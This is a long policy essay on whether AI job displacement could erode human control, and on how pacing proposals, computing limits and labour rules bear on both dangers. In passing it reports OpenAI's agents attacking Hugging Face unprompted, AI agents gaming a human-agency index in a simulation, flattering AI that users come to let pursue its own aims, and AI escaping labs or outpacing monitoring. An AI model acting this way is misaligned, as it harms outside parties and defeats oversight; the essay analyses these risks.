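Kulveit doubts that legal power will go on giving people real power. He points out that Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the name of the King, who has very little say in how it is spent. A critic replied that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, so a public losing power to AI should expect to notice. The history is right, but it also offers Kulveit some support, because the rebels won by raising armies, and people facing a largely automated army could not count on doing the same.

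Voters would also have to use their votes to protect themselves. *What is Work For?* (2026) discusses research that links exposure to automation with support for right-wing populist parties, which often don't favour wider welfare transfers. So workers who lose out to machines can't be relied on to vote for redistribution. But that research concerns earlier kinds of automation. AI also affects non-routine office work, so the people it displaces may vote differently.

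A more exotic danger is that people could become a minority of voters. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons, with unions and pledges to give their earnings to charity, and later outnumber human consumers and voters. Legislatures can prevent this at no expense, and without an international body, by not giving robots the vote.

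Ownership is harder to dismiss as a safeguard. The podcast host Rob Wiblin suggested to David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, that if people own all the AI systems, they also receive the income from them. Tom Davidson developed the point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between easily copied workers might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. The owners wouldn't need to understand the businesses either. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* observed that shareholders today often know very little about what their companies do but still make money from them.

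One weakness in this defence is that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can live on her wages, but someone who lives entirely on dividends has nothing to fall back on if the government takes her shares. Lawmakers could also let AI systems control property. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper in favour of AI-run corporations, addresses the objection that such companies would speed up disempowerment by accumulating resources. It argues that the profits from automation will flow somewhere in any case, and that governments can redistribute them to people who lose their jobs. This redistribution would also depend on the government's willingness to carry it out.

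An even bigger weakness in Davidson's objection is that most people own very little capital. Davidson accepts this, and thinks the likely result is a small group of owners, executives and officials with enormous power. His objection is therefore strong against the claim that all humans would lose power, but it hardly counters the claim that most would. A permanent oligarchy could still count as an existential catastrophe under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, though the cause would be other people using AI.

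### Norway, Oman and the curse that isn't universal

The record of real oil states is much more mixed than the word "curse" suggests. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, found the variation more interesting than the average, writing, "For every Nigeria or Venezuela there is a Norway or a Botswana". Economists also disagree about how the curse works. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, casts doubt on the version in which oil and gas crowd out manufacturing, but Drago and Laine's argument doesn't depend on that version.

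Norway is the best-known exception. It has put its oil money into a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per inhabitant. Its democratic accountability has stayed remarkably high, according to UCLA Luskin's *Can Norway Keep Its Democratic Edge Amid Rising Inequality?* Drago and Laine argue that Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, and that few countries can copy it. A researcher called Stevens made the latter point jokingly in Norad's *Will good governance cure the resource curse*.

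But this reply supports the critics as much as it supports Drago and Laine. Some of the countries that start to profit from AI will be long-established democracies, and Drago and Laine themselves cite a study which found that fairly democratic countries stayed democratic after discovering oil. Their argument is more worrying for countries that are not already democracies.

Norway can teach either side only so much because Norwegians still work, unlike people in a fully automated economy. Oil provides only about 30% of state revenue, the same share that AI profits provide in the illustration above after wages have halved. So a country could lose half its wages and still resemble Norway, one of the best-governed countries in the world, on this measure. Saudi Arabia, where oil provides 75%, is closer to the situation that Drago and Laine fear.

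Oman has succeeded without a strong democracy. *Token Taxes* lists it among countries where most citizens "live in abject poverty", but that is very hard to reconcile with the figures Drago and Laine give. Deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea earned about as much per person from its resources, but its infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Researchers attribute the generosity of Gulf monarchies such as Oman to fear of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect anyone from a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. They are probably right, which suggests that replacing people would do the most damage in the police and the army, where, unlike in a call centre, it would make a revolt harder.

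### How much displacement would it take?

Partial displacement may never bring a society close to the point where labour stops mattering, and it might not even make workers poorer. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) models the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, and estimates that it is above the wage-maximising level in all twelve industrialised economies studied. If so, a technology that reduced the share would raise pay. Consistent with Kulveit's argument, the paper also warns that if workers own little of the capital, a falling share may threaten the stability of democratic governments even while wages rise.

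A formal model in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) covers the extreme case. It combines human labour L and artificial labour Λ into a single quantity M:

M^ρ = (1 − β)a^θL^ρ + βΛ^ρ

Here β rises towards 1 as AI takes over more tasks, ρ determines how easily one kind of labour substitutes for the other, and a^θ scales the human contribution. Output depends on M and on physical capital, with weight α. If employers pay people what their work adds to output, the human share of income is (1 − α)(1 − β)a^θL^ρ / M^ρ. As β approaches 1 and artificial labour comes to dominate M, that share approaches zero, but total pay need not fall. If the share dropped from 50% to 5% while output grew twentyfold, workers would earn twice as much, but a strike would threaten only a twentieth of the economy.

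So prosperity doesn't prove that workers still have bargaining power, but the share has to fall very far before they lose most of it.

A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* raised a different difficulty, arguing that AI able to run the entire economy must already be dangerously capable, and that systems nobody understands will get rid of us before unemployment does. On this view, the argument that replacing workers leads to a loss of control fails, because people keep their leverage while automation is partial, and by the time it is complete, dangerous AI is a more urgent problem. Gradual disempowerment would matter only if AI became good enough to replace nearly everyone and still stayed obedient. That is possible, and AI companies are trying to achieve it.

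### Could obedient AI protect people?

Researchers call an AI system aligned if it reliably does what its developers or users intend. Davidson thinks aligned AI would probably prevent the disempowerment of everyone. The leaders of the main AI powers and companies could ask truthful, superhuman advisers where events were heading, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that complete disempowerment despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

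Kulveit responds by asking whom the AI would obey. If a government's systems serve the state as an institution, officials may end up rubber-stamping decisions that no person has really made. If the systems serve the president personally, the country has taken a large step towards dictatorship. Either way, ordinary citizens are not in charge. This is a good reply, but it partly concedes Davidson's point, since a dictator is a human who has kept control.

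Obedient AI might also fail to make people any wiser. Another commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* pointed out that people often prefer not to question their beliefs or think too hard, and an AI that respects those preferences won't push them to. Davidson tried to construct the most convincing version of this scenario, in which about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs sell ever more flattering systems to customers who would rather not hear warnings. Over the years, people come to accept that AI should sometimes pursue its own aims, and the minority who object lose influence because they use less AI. He found the story more convincing than he had expected, but it requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for a long time while millions of very capable systems work on fixing the misalignment.

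Individual estimates vary widely and are personal judgements that aren't based on data. One participant in the same discussion put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, or of extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy, at around 40%.

### What the argument would mean for regulation

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, labour policy becomes part of existential safety, though some policies would matter far more than others. Benefits and retraining are important for supporting people who lose their jobs, but they do little for people's power over the state. Broad ownership of AI companies, perhaps through a national fund like Norway's, would do more. So would rules that keep people in the army, the police and the courts, where they can stop an abuse by refusing to obey. Most of these measures are closer to constitutional law than to a labour ministry's usual work.

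Regulators would also need to measure the problem. Drago and Laine suggest watching for the point at which rich countries' revenues begin to look like those of oil states. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, so that point is still some way off. In *The Human Utility Factor*, Kandasamy (2026) examined 32 sets of AI rules and principles and found that none defines a level of job displacement that would count as a violation. Kandasamy proposes an index of human agency, wellbeing and economic stability. But in the paper's own simulation, AI agents found a way to score well through high automation and low redistribution, the outcome the index was meant to prevent.

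Davidson would leave most of this work for later, because people would have time to understand a slow process and powerful AI to help them respond, whereas a sudden takeover might leave no second chance. This is a sensible way for researchers to rank the two problems, but it is riskier as advice to governments, because citizens would be losing the influence they would need to respond later. Modest precautions, such as keeping human soldiers and refusing AI the vote, are easier to adopt while the public can still insist on them.

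If the argument holds only in Davidson's weaker form, the danger comes from a small group of people whose AI works as they intend, so tests for loss of control would not detect a problem. Competition law, taxation and limits on executive power would be better remedies, but an inspectorate of AI engineers would be poorly suited to administering them.

Even if the argument that replacing workers could lead to a loss of human control fails, displacement still seriously harms the people who lose their work, and governments have the usual reasons to act on it. They could do so without involving a frontier AI regulator, unless job losses and loss of control share a cause that one policy could address.

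## Do both dangers come from the same race?

Even if mass unemployment never weakened people's power over the state, job losses and loss of control over AI could still share a cause. The models that might replace office workers are mostly the same ones that might escape their makers' control. A few companies train them on similar chips, with the similar aim of building AI that can do all or most human work. Limiting the pace of development should therefore reduce both dangers. This is a reason to use one policy for both, and an international body is needed only because somebody has to enforce the limit.

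The way companies build AI supports the argument. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explains in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers train a model to predict a very large body of data and then harness the general intelligence that results, rather than designing most of its abilities one at a time. As OpenAI's models got better at prediction, powerful new abilities emerged in mathematics and cybersecurity, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A company would struggle to train a model to spot flaws in its customers' software without also teaching it most of what it needs to break into other people's.

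Job loss and existential risk are most closely linked at the AI companies themselves. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. When AI takes over AI research, some highly paid workers may lose their jobs. The same change is the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI, perhaps faster than people can check it.

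Amodei accepts much of this reasoning. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) names loss of control, misuse and "serious economic disruption" as risks of AI, and says a commercial race to the bottom can make them worse. In an earlier essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he argued that the money at stake makes it very difficult for anyone to impose restraints, because AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year".

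### Why each company goes fast

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each have to choose whether to develop slowly, with time for safety work, or fast. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, with A's result first.

| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B goes slow, A gets 3 by going slow and 4 by going fast, because it wins most of the customers. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by going slow and 1 by going fast. So A does better by going fast whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both go fast and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if both went slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless and the heads of both sincerely call for slowing down.

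Now suppose a regulator takes 2 from any company that goes fast.

| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A goes fast** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

If B goes slow, A now gets 3 by going slow and 2 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by going slow and loses 1 by going fast. Going slow is A's best choice whatever B does, so A doesn't need to trust B.

Each company does need to trust the regulator's inspectors. Without a penalty, going fast is worth 1 more than going slow whatever the other company does, so the average penalty has to be greater than 1. If inspectors catch only 40% of the companies that go fast, a penalty of 2 costs them 0.8 on average, and both companies go back to racing. The regulator would have to catch more than half of them or raise the penalty above 2.5. The penalty also has to rise if racing alone becomes more profitable. If a company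 could earn 6 instead of 4 by racing alone, it would have 4 left after paying the penalty of 2, which is still more than the 3 it would get by going slow.

A national government can inspect and penalize companies on its own territory, but not a rival abroad. The two players could just as well be governments, each afraid that the other's companies will get ahead. Supporters of strong international oversight want a body that would police everyone, using verification to catch cheats and sanctions to punish them.

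Nothing like this penalty exists yet. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September, is "morally binding" in Trump's words, and Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* contrasts this with being legally enforceable. A company that ignored it would lose some reputation and nothing else. Companies can't easily make a binding deal among themselves either, because competitors who agree to hold back their products look a lot like a cartel. Amodei thinks governments may need to grant limited exemptions from antitrust law, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

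The game fits loss of control better than it fits job displacement. A company's owners would die in an extinction, so they have a selfish reason to prefer the outcome in which both companies go slow. But they make money when their AI replaces a customer's staff. Two companies that could enforce an agreement with each other might go slowly enough to avoid disaster and then sell software that put millions of people out of work. The workers aren't players in the game, so a regulator who wants to protect them has to count their losses separately when deciding how slowly the companies should go.

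### What Amodei and Pachocki proposed

The idea that AI companies should slow down together predates the proposals of late 2026. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* set out a scheme in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. A deliberate slowdown is now called "pacing", which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as moderating when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. The post acknowledges many possible reasons for pacing but concentrates on existential risk.

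In his essay of 12 September, Amodei argued for slowing down for two reasons. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each AI company with the same access as employees. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, after which their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. NDTV Profit also describes a possible system of checkpoints, in which a model that reached a capability threshold could not advance or be sold until its developer had shown that it had particular safety properties.

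Amodei's (2026) second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, was more specific. It set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. Pacing would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* explains.

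Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will use the time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. It will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Safety research is exempt. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

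Journalists did not always distinguish a delay from a pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) ran under a headline in which Anthropic "halts" its next model, and the Common Dreams report on Sanders's December speech also described a halt. Amodei calls "stopping or pausing AI development" "infeasible and undesirable". However, Anthropic did suspend the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The company kept its smaller-scale research going and expects this to make up part of the lost time.

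A six-week delay is modest for a company that is otherwise speeding up. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Amodei calls the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

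The 14-day wait has attracted more criticism. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found it inadequate almost beyond words. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain "an extra year or two". The modelled delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI, which is only slightly worse. The estimates depend on speculative assumptions about how AI will speed up its own development, but this reason for the short delays is simple enough to be convincing.

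The same estimate shows why Amodei also wants coordination with China. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. If American companies waited 60 days each time and Chinese companies didn't, the 126 days lost would use up roughly a third to two thirds of that lead. This comparison is rough because Chinese developers may partly rely on following American ones, but a US law alone would leave American companies in the position of the slow player who gets 0.

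Anthropic's decision to slow down by itself conflicts with the game's prediction that no company would. Amodei's explanation is a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts good safety practices attracts recruits and customers, and its rivals then copy it. In the game, a reward of 2 for going slow has the same effect as a penalty of 2 for going fast, so this would work if the reward were big enough. Anthropic's shares did rise by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, and that Anthropic's share prospectus had warned investors that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. Nobody outside the company could check the original start date, so a rival deciding whether to slow down too would have to trust what Anthropic said about it.

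Embedded evaluators are meant to solve that problem. But the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in without giving them the full access the companies had promised.

### A limit based on prediction

Pachocki's proposal of 22 November is closer to a speed limit that several companies could share. He wants them to compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, meaning the next word or fragment of text or code. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

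log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

A lower score is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Its log-perplexity, using natural logarithms, would be about 0.69. On a set of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and more recent models have gone below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, although Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that this is an extrapolation and not the limit he wants.

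Developers would commit to staying behind common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers check a model's written reasoning for signs of unwanted behaviour. He set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also didn't specify who would verify that a company had reached the milestone, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The proposal therefore offers a way to measure speed, which the game needs, but no inspector or penalty.

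Both men's stated reasons for slowing down are about safety, not jobs. Pachocki fears that from 2027 AI could accelerate its own training faster than researchers learn to monitor it. Amodei mentions economic disruption as a risk of AI, but it isn't one of the two concerns that he says convinced him. He would spend the extra time on better operations, alignment, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and testing, none of which would help workers who lose their jobs to AI. He also says that pacing would give society more time for public deliberation, which could include employment, but he doesn't say so.

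Amodei, one of the most prominent advocates of slowing down, thinks that both dangers are real and that a race makes both worse, but he proposes separate policies for them. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called in June for mandatory tests for risks including loss of control, while Anthropic published an economic framework of capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a bigger social safety net.

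### Would slower development protect jobs?

He may be right to do so, because companies can replace workers with models that already exist. Rojas found that Anthropic's existing models all remained on sale during the delay. Suppose an insurance office employs 100 claims clerks, and today's AI could do the work of 30 of them if the office learned to use it properly. The office has replaced 10 so far. If every laboratory stopped training new models tomorrow, the office could still cut 20 more jobs.

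The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations, and that this limits the speed of progress. If he is right, much of the job displacement of the next few years will come from existing models, as employers work out how to use them. A penalty on AI developers also wouldn't affect the competition that pushes employers to automate, and even an AI company with no rivals would want to sell to all of those employers.

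Developers can also make AI more useful without crossing a limit like Pachocki's. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Most of the progress in between came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. An industry agreement in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity would have permitted nearly all of that progress, along with any effects it had on employment. Pachocki acknowledges that this is a problem for safety too, so he wants other measurements alongside perplexity.

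Success in making AI safe could even speed up displacement. If a bank keeps its loan officers because AI sometimes ignores instructions, it can let them go once the developer fixes the problem. Under Amodei's thresholds, a company may proceed when its safeguards catch up with its model's abilities, so better safety research puts the model on sale sooner. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Such a limit might well help people stay in control, but an AI only slightly above human level could still do nearly everybody's job.

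The argument from a common cause is much stronger over the long run. In the insurance office, a lasting limit would protect the other 70 clerks, whose work today's AI can't do. If most displacement will come from models nobody has built yet, a permanent ban on superintelligence, such as the one in Sanders's bill, might save more jobs than any employment law. A delay of a few months would do little. Governments could use the time to prepare, but few could redesign their benefits or tax systems in 126 days.

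Rules on the use of AI at work have the opposite weakness. A law could require the insurance office to consult its staff for a year before replacing anyone, and a dangerous model could still escape from a laboratory before any insurer had bought it. The exception is a rule for the laboratory's own workplace. Amodei's waiting period is a temporary ban on giving a new model the job of AI researcher, and it addresses loss of control because that job involves developing AI.

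### Which measures act on which danger

A tax on automation would protect workers and reduce the profits that companies are racing for, but it would not stop the race unless it charged companies for going fast. A tax that took half of every result in the first game would leave each company with 1.5 if both went slow and 0.5 if both went fast. If only one went fast, it would keep 2 and the other would get 0, so each company would still do better by going fast.

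| Instrument | Effect on job displacement | Effect on loss of control and existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on computing power for training | Small at first, because employers keep today's models; large if the limit lasts | Delays more dangerous models, but more efficient training weakens the limit |
| Limit on all computing power, including for running models | Makes AI labour scarcer and more expensive | Slows training and AI-run research; existing models remain |
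| Pre-release tests | Almost none, since a safe model can still replace workers | Can keep a dangerous model off the market, but it may already be running inside the laboratory |
| Waiting periods before AI research use | A delay of perhaps a few months | Gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next |
| Capability thresholds | Protect jobs that only a more capable model could do, until its developer meets the safety conditions | Strong, if the measurements capture the dangerous abilities and outsiders can check them |
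| Taxes on automation | Reduce the savings from replacing people | Weak; less money for training, but the same reason to race |
| Dismissal rules | Protect people who have jobs, but not those whom employers never hire | Almost none |

The best candidate for a single policy to address both dangers is a limit on all computing power. Like Sanders's data-centre moratorium, it would restrict running AI as well as training it. Suppose AI does a clerk's work for $10 an hour and the clerk earns $25. If a shortage of computing power tripled the price of AI to $30, the office would keep the clerk. The same shortage would leave less computing power for training dangerous models. It would also make AI more expensive for hospitals and medical researchers, who would have to outbid insurers for it.

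Regulators would have to tighten such a limit regularly. One METR researcher, whom thezvi quotes, thinks that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently rather than from having more of it. If efficiency doubled, the same number of chips could do twice as much clerical work and train a better model, so regulators would have to halve the limit to keep its effect the same. They would also have to decide which danger to set it for, because the limit needed to protect clerks' jobs may be far lower than the one needed to keep AI under control.

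## How strong is the evidence for each danger?

To choose a sensible limit on computing power, regulators would need some idea of how likely each danger is. For job displacement, they have payroll records covering millions of workers, although economists disagree about how to interpret them. For existential risk, they have some alarming incidents, a theory about where such incidents could lead, and expert opinion.

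### The missing young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from ADP, which runs payroll for many American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, then compared 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups with people of the same age in the other three.

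Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. For every 100 young people who worked in the more exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 by the end. There would have been 110 if those occupations had grown as fast as the less exposed ones. 89 is 19% below 110, which is the widely reported gap. On the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

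Experienced workers show no comparable gap. This is one of the better reasons to suspect AI, because a general slump in software, for example, would presumably hurt 45-year-old programmers too. The losses are also concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's model Claude mainly to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to help with their own work.

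The 19% shortfall arose mostly because employers hired fewer young workers, not because a fifth of them lost their jobs. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell. Growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss, so total employment in the age group was only 1.9% lower than in November 2022. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the exposed occupations. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, it would come to about 12 jobs for every 1,000 in the sample.

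Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread job displacement. Across all ages, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%, compared with about 6% for the whole sample.

That growth shows that exposure to AI is not the same as job loss. Staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that about 40% of jobs worldwide could be affected by AI, "not necessarily eliminated, but changed", according to an article republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce.

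The fall in hiring also matters for the choice of remedy. Dismissal rules don't help graduates who can't get hired, and could hurt them by making employers more reluctant to take on staff they can't easily let go.

### Is it AI, or working from home?

Irene Chang, who graduated in engineering in May 2026, told KERA News that she had applied for around 450 jobs and had about 19 interviews without getting an offer (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026). She thinks AI may be part of the reason, but she has no way of knowing, because employers don't tell people about jobs they decided not to create. Economists have much the same problem when they try to measure AI's effect on hiring across the economy.

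The most serious rival explanation is remote work. Beginners learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, and managers find it harder to supervise them from a distance. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work caused damage that many studies have attributed to AI. The effects are hard to separate because AI and remote work affect largely the same occupations. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for both, while electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical.

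Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. When they looked at AI exposure alone, it predicted that by 2025 the share of new hires going to junior workers would fall about 5 percentage points more in occupations well above average in exposure than in those well below. Exposure to remote work alone predicted about the same. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that remote work has shifted about one in 20 new hires of financial analysts from a junior to a senior worker, relative to construction carpenters.

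The timing supports those who doubt that AI caused the weak job market for young workers. The economist David Deming points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning) that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, likewise notes that youth unemployment began to rise before AI spread widely.

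Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a reasonable answer. Even among occupations that are hard to do from home, young people's employment has grown more slowly in those more exposed to AI, such as bank teller and receptionist. In one version of their analysis, the gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points, and allowing for remote work reduces it only to about 15. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in junior hiring. They suspect the disagreement comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler relied on online profiles and job advertisements. The two teams also define "junior" differently, one by age and the other by type of position.

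Other weaknesses in the payroll study are harder to answer. The 18-point gap shrinks to about 9 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. They don't know whether this adjustment removes a distortion or part of AI's effect, because AI may be best at the written knowledge that universities teach. Exposed occupations also did unusually well early in the pandemic and then declined, so some of the decline only reversed a boom. But by November 2022 they were roughly back to their 2018 and 2019 levels, and they have kept declining since.

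The biggest problem is probably that the result is much weaker in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the margin of error included zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The same three economists concede in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that this raises legitimate doubts about how far their results apply to the wider economy.

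Official payroll records offer some evidence that AI is reducing young people's employment. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI. But hiring began to drop immediately after ChatGPT's release, which may be too early for AI to be the cause. Few employers can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks, and Lambert and Schindler doubt that large effects on hiring could have started in late 2022.

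### Graduates without jobs

If AI were keeping large numbers of young people out of work, unemployment among new graduates should have jumped by now. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looks for such a jump in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official US unemployment rate. The paper focuses on June, July and August 2026 because many graduates enter the job market in summer, and because 2026 may be the first year in which workplaces used enough AI for the effect to show.

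Fairlie and Wu found no spike in young graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also had not risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who said they wanted a job but didn't count as officially unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence linking graduates' unemployment that summer to remote work.

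The level of unemployment is a poor guide to AI's effect. KERA News reported that recent graduates had an unemployment rate of 5.7% in June, against 4.1% for all workers. But the graduate rate was below its summer averages since 2022, which TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* puts at between 6.3% and 7.8%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could be right about exposed occupations even if Fairlie and Wu are right about unemployment. A graduate who hoped to be a data analyst and now works as a physiotherapist's assistant isn't counted as unemployed, but she is missing from the payroll of the firm that would once have hired her. AI may therefore be closing the usual way into some professions without leaving many people out of work. That is a loss for her and possibly for the profession, which will have fewer experienced analysts in ten years, but it is far from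 the mass unemployment that Sanders and the red lines campaigners warn about.

Evidence from outside the United States is also mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) summarises an IMF working paper from October covering 110 economies. After ChatGPT's release, online vacancies in exposed occupations declined relative to others, but junior vacancies didn't decline significantly more than senior ones. The IMF's economists therefore found signs of an effect on exposed work, but not the disproportionate effect on beginners that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report. A German study published the same month found no statistically significant effect on young workers after allowing for remote work and the recession. It attributes falling youth employment mainly to the recession.

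Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms from June to August 2026 about how they expected AI to affect hiring. Among firms that hire beginners, 31% expected AI to reduce this hiring over the next two years, 5.5% expected an increase, and 63% expected no effect. For experienced workers, 25% expected less hiring and 10% expected more, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis that AI would make experienced people more sought after.

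Firms with falling revenue that expected further falls were the most likely to predict cuts, and 42% of them thought AI would reduce their hiring of beginners. A struggling firm may well turn to AI to save money, but it may also blame AI because that is less embarrassing than admitting it has too few customers.

In an experiment, Rost and Stephany also asked some managers to imagine needing more capacity for routine work, such as data maintenance, and others to imagine needing it for work that requires judgement. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Beginners may therefore be safer for now in jobs that require judgement, though this protection will weaken if AI gets better at that work.

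| Study | What it compares | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers aged 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | 19% gap by June 2026 | Much weaker in national survey data |
| Tucker | Workers aged 22–24 in more and less exposed industries and states | 12% fall in the most exposed over ten quarters | Starts suspiciously soon after ChatGPT's release |
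| Lambert and Schindler | Junior share of hiring, by exposure to AI and to remote work | Remote work explains most of what AI seemed to | Covers only relative hiring, up to 2025 |
| Fairlie and Wu | New graduates with older graduates and with young non-graduates | No significant rise in unemployment in summer 2026 | Misses graduates who settled for other work |
| Rost and Stephany | German managers' expectations | 31% expect to hire fewer beginners because of AI | Forecasts, not actual hiring |

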